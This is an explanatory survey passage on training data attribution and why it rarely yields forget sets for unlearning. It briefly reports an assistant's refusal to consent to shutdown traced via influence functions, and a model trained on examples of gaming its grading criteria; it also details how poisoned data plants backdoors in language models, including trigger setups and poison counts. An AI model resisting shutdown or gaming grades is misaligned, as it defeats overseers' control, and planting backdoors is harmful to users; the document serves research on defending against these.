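Unlearning methods need a forget set, but researchers don't know which training examples gave a large pretrained model a particular behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments with corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the developer had found only some of the corrupted examples. Training data attribution looks for the examples behind a behaviour by estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output.

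### The leave-one-out effect

To trace a behaviour, researchers first have to express it as a number. For a fact, they usually take the model's loss on the correct answer. Harmful advice has no single correct wording, so *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) suggests generating several answers to a prompt that brings out the behaviour, having another model score how strongly each answer shows it, and weighting each answer's gradient by its score. The paper cites an experiment by Jaburi and colleagues in which removing the training examples found this way reduced emergent misalignment about as much as, and sometimes more than, filtering with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text.

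Write $f(D)$ for this number after training on the data $D$. The leave-one-out effect of example $i$ is the change when the model is retrained without it:

$$f(D\setminus\{i\})-f(D).$$

The memorisation score and cross-influence are leave-one-out effects with the sign reversed, averaged over many training runs. Measuring a leave-one-out effect directly takes at least one retraining per example. At Llama2-7b's 184,000 GPU-hours per run, testing a thousand documents would take 184 million GPU-hours. Even then, chance differences between training runs might hide the effect of a single document.

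### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided retraining by calculating how the trained weights would move if one example counted slightly more. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$. Training on $n$ examples finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. If $z$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, training minimises $R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead and reaches a new optimum $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$. At an optimum the gradient is zero, so

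$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\varepsilon$ is also zero. At $\varepsilon=0$ that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

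$H$ is the Hessian of $R$, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Each example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$. By the chain rule, the loss on a query $q$ then changes by about

$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive value means that $z$ helped the model with $q$. Without $H^{-1}$, this would be the plain dot product of gradients that also predicts collateral damage. The inverse Hessian gives more influence to an example that pushes the weights in a direction where the loss on the other examples barely rises. When Koh and Liang left out $H^{-1}$ for a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of the same digit as the test image appeared to help, although many actually did harm.

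We can check the formula on a model with one weight, $\theta$, trained on the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$ for each example $z$. The best estimate is the mean, 4. At that point the gradient of the loss on 10 is $4-10=-6$, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that deleting 10 changes the estimate by $\frac14\times(-6)=-1.5$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. The predicted change is too small because the formula uses the curvature from all four examples, and only three remain after the deletion. With $n$ examples and the same gradient, the formula predicts $-6/n$ and the exact change is $-6/(n-1)$, so the difference is negligible with a million examples.

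The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has been trained to reach it. Logistic regression meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang tested the formula there on handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

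### Scaling up to language models

Neither assumption holds for a language model. The Hessian is also far too large to invert, with $10^{18}$ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues nevertheless applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible. With these changes, the formula approximates how the model would respond to extra weight on an example while a penalty kept the model's weights and outputs close to their current values, rather than the result of retraining. The researchers therefore expect it to miss large reorganisations of the network during training.

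They inverted the matrix using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion. EK-FAC then corrects the scale along each of the main directions these two matrices define.

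Once the inverse has been computed, each query needs only one multiplication by it, followed by a dot product with the gradient of every training text. Computing those gradients for a whole pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would repeat this for every query. They tried two ways to reduce the cost. One was to score only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. The other was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, and then compute each training gradient once for all of them. Even so, they searched only a fraction of the corpus.

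One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short phrases with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top two texts shared a theme with the answer but few of its words. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is sorry that its crew can't stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. The calculation covered only pretraining, but the assistant that gave the answer had also been fine-tuned, which may have contributed to the refusal.

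### Following the training run

Influence functions look only at the finished model. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the gradients during training. A step on example $z$ lowers the loss on query $q$ by about the step size $\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients, and TracIn adds up these products over versions of the model saved at different times $t$:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_t).$$

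TracIn's method adds up an example's contributions to each training step, but leaves out how an early step changes the later ones. Suppose a model learns from 1, 2, 3 and 10 by starting at 0 and taking two steps, each equal to an eighth of the summed differences between the four numbers and the current estimate. It moves to 2 and then to 3. The number 10 contributes $10/8=1.25$ to the first step and $(10-2)/8=1$ to the second, so TracIn's method would give a total of 2.25. But a higher estimate after the first step makes the second step smaller, which cancels half of the first contribution and reduces the total to $0.625+1=1.625$. Without the 10, the same two steps end at about 1.22, so the true effect of including it is about 1.78.

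*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this accounting for whole neural networks. It gives every training example a weight that multiplies the example's loss whenever it appears in training, and calculates the derivative of the final output with respect to each of these weights. The calculation starts from the finished model and goes back through training one step at a time. At each step, it finds how a change in the model would have altered the final output, and uses this to calculate the contribution of each example in that batch. Subtracting the derivatives for a set of examples from the output predicts what the output would have been if the model had been trained without them.

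The backward pass uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which reconstructs the model's earlier states without storing all of them. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the example weights have smooth effects, so many standard procedures have to be modified first. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have changed. The other methods are mostly meant to predict the average change over possible runs.

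**Datamodels** take a more direct route. Researchers train many models on random subsets $S$ of the data, record the output of each, and fit a linear formula to the results:

$$\hat f(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i.$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$. Grosse and colleagues point out that such methods don't scale to large models because they require repeated training. TRAK aims to make the same kind of prediction with only a few trained models. It approximates the network's output as a linear function of the weights near the end of training, reduces the dimension of each example's gradient with a random projection, and applies a formula much like the influence function to the projected gradients.

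### Matching text instead of tracing causes

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. It finds and shows these passages within seconds, without using the model's weights. *DataDignity* (2026) matches more loosely, with a small network trained to recognise which document an answer came from.

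*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which estimates how training data shaped the model. Either method can find documents that the other misses. A text search may find all fifty documents that give the bridge's opening date, yet deleting any one of them would change almost nothing. A search for the wording of the shutdown answer would probably miss the text about the man in the desert.

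A match is still useful for checking whether a model copied a passage, or for helping a developer find candidates for a forget set. Grosse and colleagues used word overlap to narrow their search, but they warn that this hides cases where a model has generalised between texts with few words in common.

### The linear datamodelling score

To compare attribution methods, researchers check their predictions against retrained models. They draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, train a model on each and record its output $f(S_j)$. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores $\tau_i$ for the examples in it. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

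$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\left(\Big[\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big]_{j=1}^{M},\;\big[f(S_j)\big]_{j=1}^{M}\right).$$

A score of 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The size of the predicted changes doesn't matter. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence function predicts changes in the mean of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and −1.5 when each number is deleted separately, while the true changes are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and −2. Each prediction is three-quarters of the true change, but the order is right, so the score is 1.

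Adding up separate scores for training examples fails when the examples can replace one another, as the documents about the bridge can. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a small case with four groups of training data, where the output requires at least one of the first two groups and at least one of the last two.

The table compares MAGIC with methods that need less compute, on models of increasing size. The results for the image model and Gemma-2B come from Ilyas and Engstrom, and those for GPT-2 come from Quirke and colleagues. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) supplies the 92-million-parameter row and the lower figure for the image model. SOURCE approximates the training run by dividing it into a few segments, and TrackStar is an influence function with compressed gradients.

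| Model | Parameters | Training traced | MAGIC | Cheaper methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | 10 million | Full training | 0.91–0.96 | About 0.25 |
| GPT-2-style model | 92 million | Fine-tuning on short stories | 0.995 | – |
| GPT-2 | 125 million | Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 0.98 | SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26, TrackStar 0.18 |
| Gemma-2B | 2 billion | Fine-tuning on instructions | 0.97 | About 0 |

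MAGIC's lead is very large, though part of it may come from the fixed randomness, since methods that predict an average run can't account for how a particular run differs from it. The predictions also get worse as more data is deleted. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the image model's score fell from 0.91 when they deleted a random 1% of the data to 0.78 when they deleted 5%. Because a forget set isn't a random sample, a high score on random deletions doesn't guarantee a good prediction for the deletion a developer wants to make.

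### What the methods cost

MAGIC scores every training example for one query in a single backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A single query about the original training of Llama2-7b would therefore take between 550,000 and 920,000 GPU-hours. For a single image query, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, the running time of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with further queries, whereas MAGIC's grows in proportion to the number of queries.

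Chen and colleagues reduce the computation per query by running a mixture of queries through each backward pass and estimating the separate results from several mixtures. For 500 queries to the 92-million-parameter model, 100 passes gave a score of 0.55, compared with 0.995 for 500 passes. The lower score is still better than SOURCE's on GPT-2, although the two tests used different data.

MAGIC and SOURCE also need intermediate states of the training run, and companies that publish a model's weights often publish only the final ones. Quirke and colleagues therefore limit these methods to fine-tuning for models such as Llama and Qwen. To trace what such a model learned in pretraining, an outsider has to use influence functions, and can do so only if the training data is available.

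### Tests on language models in 2026

Nobody can retrain a 52-billion-parameter model hundreds of times to compute a score, so researchers working on pretraining have looked for other checks. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every sentence they could find that used a certain grammatical construction, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test sentences that only the model trained on all the data handled correctly. The removed sentences were the likely source of that ability, so an attribution method should rank them highly.

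Many features of a sentence affect its influence, so the researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on an incorrect twin. For constructions such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction. The highest share was 30% for reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") and 35% for facts. A top-ranked sentence without the construction isn't necessarily a mistake, since "the boy hurt his knee" may also help a model learn how "himself" works. But a developer who built a forget set from the top-ranked sentences would collect many that don't show the target. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity did worst.

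They also tested BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best attribution method on one other construction, but did worse on everything else, including facts.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that text search worked much better than most gradient methods. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the constant value returned by a made-up function, so the model could have learned that value only from the documents about the function. BM25, a text search method, found these documents reliably because they contained the function's unusual name. The paper attributes much of the gradient methods' poor performance to the loss. If the model gives a token the probability $p$,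 the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of $1-p$, so a token predicted with 99% confidence counts for only a hundredth as much as it would without this factor. Once a model has learned a fact well, the words that state it therefore add almost nothing to the document's score.

They removed the factor by using a loss based on the odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They also scored each document by its few most influential tokens rather than all of them. Together, the two changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

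A retraining test on a separate set of facts is better evidence that the method finds causes. Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they deleted the most documents, the new loss alone increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

Quirke and colleagues came closest to choosing a forget set for a dangerous subject. They started with a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, drawn mostly from WMDP's forget set, and used MAGIC to score each token's contribution to the model's performance on WMDP's biology questions. They then retrained without the 10% of tokens that scored highest. The loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when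 they removed a random 10%.

MAGIC clearly picked out tokens that mattered, but removing them had only a small effect. A rise of 0.062 would lower the probability of a correct answer from 0.50 to about 0.47. The search also covered only the fine-tuning data, which the researchers had chosen for its hazardous content. A developer tracing the same knowledge through an ordinary pretraining corpus would have to search far more text, most of it harmless.

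## Why does tracing seldom yield a set of examples to remove?

Attribution methods score each training example, and a developer who wants a forget set has to turn those scores into a list of examples to delete. The obvious method, taking the examples with the highest scores, can fail even when every score is correct, as with the fifty documents about the bridge.

### Two documents and one fact

Suppose a model can learn a fact from either of two documents. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but deleting both removes the fact. A developer who ranked documents by this effect would put both at the bottom, even though they are the only two that teach the model the fact.

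Now suppose the model needs both documents to learn where a bridge's engineer was born, because one names the engineer and the other gives that person's birthplace. Deleting either document removes the fact, so each has an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, but deleting both documents has an effect of only 1.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, assigns credits that add up to the whole result. Ghorbani and Zou proposed using it for training data in 2019. If examples are added one at a time, each gets credit for the change that follows its addition. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. When either of two documents is enough, the first one added gets all the credit, and when the model needs both, the second one does. Each document comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½ in both cases.

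| | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Smallest deletion that removes the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 0 | ½ | Both documents |
| The model needs both | 1 | ½ | Either document |

The values now add up to the total effect, but they are the same in two situations that require different deletions. They also don't help a developer choose between two documents when deleting either would work. That choice depends on what else the model learns from each document, as it did with the facts about Ana and Ben. Each of the fifty documents with the bridge's opening date has a Shapley value of 0.02, and a developer can delete any forty-nine of them without removing the date from the model.

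Computing exact Shapley values also requires a trained model for every subset of the data, which is over a million models for 20 examples. Scoring whole sets of documents would avoid the problem of adding up individual scores, but there are about $3\times10^{53}$ different sets of ten in a million documents.

### What influence functions estimate

In practice the scores are not exact either. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence functions with actual retraining and divided the discrepancy into five parts:

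- Retraining starts from random weights, while an influence function describes a small move away from the finished ones.
- The small constant on the Hessian's diagonal acts as a penalty on moving far.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of what changes in a comparison run is the effect of training for longer.
- The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
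- Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

A model with two weights, both starting at zero, shows why the starting point matters. It fits one training example perfectly when $w_1+w_2=2$ and another when $w_1=2$, so training on both gives $w_1=2$ and $w_2=0$. If the developer deletes the second example and continues training from these weights, nothing changes, because the model already fits the first example. Retraining from zero on the first example alone raises both weights equally and stops at $w_1=w_2=1$. The influence function predicts no change from the deletion, because the gradient of the loss on a perfectly fitted example is zero. For a query whose output is $w_1$, it predicts 2, but retraining gives 1.

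In every neural network that Bae and colleagues tested, the first three parts accounted for most of the discrepancy. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining. Write $\theta^s$ for the finished weights and $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the model's prediction on training input $x_i$. To estimate the effect of removing example $z$, influence functions approximate the weights that minimise

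$$\frac1N\sum_i D\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big)-\frac1N L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2,$$

where $D$ measures how far a prediction has drifted from the finished model's. Minimising this raises the loss on $z$ while holding everything else roughly in place, so it closely resembles gradient ascent with a retain term.

The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the measured change in test loss for five networks that classify handwritten digits. "Local objective" means the formula above.

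| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished weights | Local objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The researchers deleted only 20 examples per network, one at a time, so the low correlations are imprecise, but the high ones are too consistent to be due to chance. Bae and colleagues consider this good news, because the local estimate still finds mislabelled examples. The estimate is less useful for untraining, which is judged against a model retrained from scratch. The estimates also get worse as more data is deleted. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share, the error from the straight-line approximation and the gap between the two starting points both rose sharply.

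### When the random seed matters more than the example

Even retraining from scratch without an example may not show what effect that example had. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) removed training images one at a time from two tiny datasets, 150 handwritten digits and 500 everyday pictures from CIFAR-10. They repeated the training ten times with and without each image, took five versions of the model from late in each run, and tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. Researchers usually treat an effect with a p-value above 0.05 in such a test as indistinguishable from noise.

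When a small convolutional network had different starting weights in each run, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the pictures. When the starting weights were fixed and only the order of the data changed, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. But a vision transformer, a more complex type of network, had an average of 0.79 on the digits even with fixed starting weights. Nguyen and colleagues found that few pairs of training and test images had a stable effect, and they advise using attribution only for such pairs. Because they kept the datasets small in order to test every pair, the figures don't carry over directly to language models.

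*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes the leave-one-out effect as noisy rather than broken. Deleting one example from a large dataset slightly shifts the distribution of models that training could produce, and detecting that shift takes many training runs. If the shift is a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, a developer must train about 800 models with the example and 800 without it for the shift to reach twice its standard error. If the shift is a hundredth, the developer needs about 80,000 of each.

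They therefore want attribution methods to predict the whole distribution. An example can matter without changing the average. In a small regression problem, removing one training point hardly moved the average prediction for a certain input but made the retrained models disagree much more. This point's influence would count under the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition of unlearning, which compares distributions, but would barely show up in a score based on averages.

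Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum, that influence functions approximate the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight throughout a long training run. They report that common attribution methods can predict the leave-one-out distribution well, but Nguyen and colleagues found that none of their four methods predicted the average effects. Both findings may be right, because when a deletion hardly changes the distribution, even a prediction of no change is close.

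MAGIC avoids this noise by scoring examples for one particular training run, which may be what a developer wants for a model already in use. Less noise brings the scores closer to each example's true effect, but that effect is close to zero when other examples can replace it.

### Facts, procedures and the documents behind them

How much training examples overlap depends on what the model has learned from them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied influence functions to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

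For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Ruis and colleagues found worked steps for many of the arithmetic problems elsewhere in the five million documents, so the answers were available but had little influence.

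Documents that showed how to do the calculation ranked highly instead. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for every slope question included at least one that gave the method in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. A document that influenced one slope question tended to have a similar influence on others with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions had no such correlation. Questions and answers from the programming site Stack Exchange appeared near the top about ten times as often as their share of the data would predict.

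Deleting the top-ranked documents would be a poor way to remove a model's ability to calculate slopes, because each contributed little and many would be ordinary code and school mathematics that the model needs for other things. If more dangerous skills draw on training data in the same way, the most influential documents for writing exploits might be largely programming tutorials. This is an extrapolation, because Ruis and colleagues tested only simple mathematics.

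It is not clear that facts depend on fewer documents than skills do. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total positive influence for mathematics than for facts. Ruis and colleagues say this may be noise, but they also suggest that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it. They sampled only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so they can't rule out that the mathematics depends on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely. They tested the effect of deleting influential documents only in fine-tuning, where it lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones.

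The documents that state a fact may not be the ones that most affect a model's answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced the tracing method TrackStar and used it to search all the training data (160 billion tokens in 365 million passages) of an eight-billion-parameter model. They compared it with the text search BM25 on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They measured a retrieved passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose.

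BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that contained the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that raised the probability of the answer. Many of TrackStar's passages stated the fact, while others reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common or what kind of answer fits a question. A model might say that Carleton College is in the USA partly because it has read about many other American colleges. Deleting every passage about Carleton would not remove that guess, and deleting the passages behind it would damage answers about other colleges.

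The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models and in models trained on more text, so the problem may shrink with scale. However, the test measures the effect of training a model on a passage again, which isn't the same as the effect of leaving the passage out from the start. Training once more on a document that gives the bridge's opening date may raise the date's probability a little, even if deleting that document from the original data would have changed nothing.

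### Harmless-looking data that carries a trait

In the cases so far, a developer could at least recognise a relevant document by reading it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where this is impossible, which they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, which didn't mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes replied with lines such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

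The effect requires the student and teacher to start from the same model. It appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and other researchers have found it in small open models. It also depends on how the student is trained. LoRA, the method in the title of the 2026 paper, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In a later experiment with Gemma-3-4b-it, a trait also passed to the student when all the weights were trained, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued.

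A text search for cats would not find these number sequences. A gradient-based method might, because it doesn't depend on the words, but a developer who checked its results would see only numbers and have no independent reason to believe the ranking.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe that later experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*. They found that the effect of such data can also depend on the harmless data around it. They told a teacher version of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that began with the name Michael. These lists, which contained no German, were the "poisoned" data. The "clean" data were lists that the ordinary model wrote in reply to prompts with another name or no name.

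A student model fine-tuned on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced it in at most 4% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

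Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with the German-speaking teacher. It mostly links the trait to the task, which is the larger feature, and the trait then doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the model predicts that the student shows this fraction of the trait when the name appears:

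$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}.$$

$q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, while $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$, $c=1{,}500$ and $q=1$, the formula gives 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean ones are added. If the clean data is unrelated to the task, $q$ is 0 and adding more of it has no effect. This matches a test in which general instructions replaced the clean lists and the student gave no German answers. The formula is incomplete, because enough poisoned lists can teach Gemma-3-4b-it the trait without any clean data.

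This is the case of the two documents that the model needs together, but with whole datasets instead of documents. Either dataset alone gives 0% and both give 72%, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 72 points and a Shapley value of 36. The clean lists score as high as the poisoned ones, and deleting either set would remove the backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when some trigger is present). A developer would presumably prefer to delete the lists from the German-speaking teacher, but can't identify them from the scores and has to know where the lists came from.

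The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When shown new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%, but adding the same number of correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%.

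They also tried a safety technique called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour to the training examples that show it, in the hope that the model won't behave that way without the instruction. They trained Qwen3-8B only on examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, with such an instruction. Under the same instruction, it then gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions, up from 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the training examples were clean ones without the instruction, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%.

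The experiments used small models and poisons that the researchers built themselves, and nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA. The results still show that a developer can't always establish that a batch of data is safe by training a model on it separately and finding nothing wrong.

### Deleting the part that someone has found

A developer who suspects poisoning will usually identify only some of the bad examples, and removing those may help little. Clarke and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B began to answer Michael in German when it was trained on about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones. If a developer found and deleted 4,500 of 5,000 poisoned lists and retrained from scratch, the remaining 500 might still be enough to plant the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues also cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion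 parameters using about 250 poisoned documents, however much clean data there was.

In both cases, retraining without the listed examples would be perfect untraining, but the backdoor would remain. So the failures that Triantafillou and colleagues cite, where untraining methods had only some of the corrupted data, don't necessarily mean that the methods were bad at untraining. The developer needed concept removal, and poisoned number lists are an extreme case of a forget set that doesn't identify the behaviour behind it. A method that generalised from 4,500 of the lists might remove the effect of the other 500, or it might remove the model's ability to continue a sequence of numbers.

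The removal step can also fail. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) found that existing unlearning methods did not remove the effects of poisoned data from image classifiers and language models.

### Using attribution to predict the retrained model

Attribution has worked better for carrying out a deletion that someone had already specified. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness of gradient ascent that it calls the missing targets problem. Gradient ascent should raise the loss on a forgotten example only to the level it would have in a retrained model, but nobody knows that level, and it differs between examples. Any single stopping point is therefore too early for some and too late for others.

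They first tested unlearning with the target outputs already known. They retrained image classifiers without the forget set, recorded the outputs, and fine-tuned the original model to match them on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. The fine-tuning used less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, and the model's outputs came close to those of the retrained models on new images too. Partial retraining from scratch needed more than 60% of the compute of full retraining to do as well on the forget set.

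They then replaced the real targets with predictions from datamodels, the linear formulas fitted to many retrained models. If $f_x(\theta)$ is the original model's output on input $x$ and $\beta_i(x)$ is the estimated contribution of training example $i$, the predicted output after deleting the forget set $S$ is

$$h(x)=f_x(\theta)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i(x).$$

Fine-tuning the model towards $h(x)$ worked almost as well as using the real outputs. Georgiev and colleagues compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, image by image, and their method came much closer to retraining than earlier gradient methods. Some of those earlier methods did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. The remaining errors were largest on the retain set, possibly because the fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting.

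Each image's effect on itself (its memorisation score) was enough to make predictions for randomly chosen forget sets. For forget sets that weren't random, leaving out the contributions between different images made the predictions clearly worse, because similar images also support one another.

A formula that adds up separate contributions can still miss redundancy. Suppose researchers fit it to models trained on random halves of a dataset that contains the fifty documents about the bridge. The probability that a random half leaves out all fifty is about $10^{-15}$, so practically every model learns the date and every document's estimated contribution is close to zero. The formula then predicts that deleting all fifty changes nothing, although a model trained without them wouldn't learn the date. This evidently wasn't a serious problem for Georgiev and colleagues' forget sets, but it might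 be for a set that contains every copy of a fact.

They also succeed only at untraining. The method starts with a complete list of examples and predicts what the model would do without them, so it needs the forget set that tracing was supposed to supply. If the list contains only nine tenths of the poisoned examples, even a perfect prediction will reproduce the model that retraining on the remaining data would give, including any backdoor created by the poisoned examples left in.

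The experiments used two small image tasks, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet called Living-17. Fitting the datamodels for CIFAR-10 required between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained models. Georgiev and colleagues exclude this compute from their comparison because a developer fits the datamodels only once and can reuse them for later requests. After many requests, though, the model may have changed too much for the datamodels to remain accurate. Estimating the contributions with TRAK took a thousandth of the compute and gave worse results than the full datamodels, but still better results than the earlier methods.

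Georgiev and colleagues left language models to future work. An image classifier for CIFAR-10 has ten outputs to predict, while a language model has one for each of tens of thousands of tokens at every position in a text. The researchers expect that predicting all of these directly would take too much computation without new techniques.

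## Does planning for removal before training avoid these problems?

All the methods so far start from a finished model that nobody designed with removal in mind. A developer who expects deletion requests, or knows in advance that some subjects are dangerous, can instead change how the model is trained.

### Splitting the data into shards

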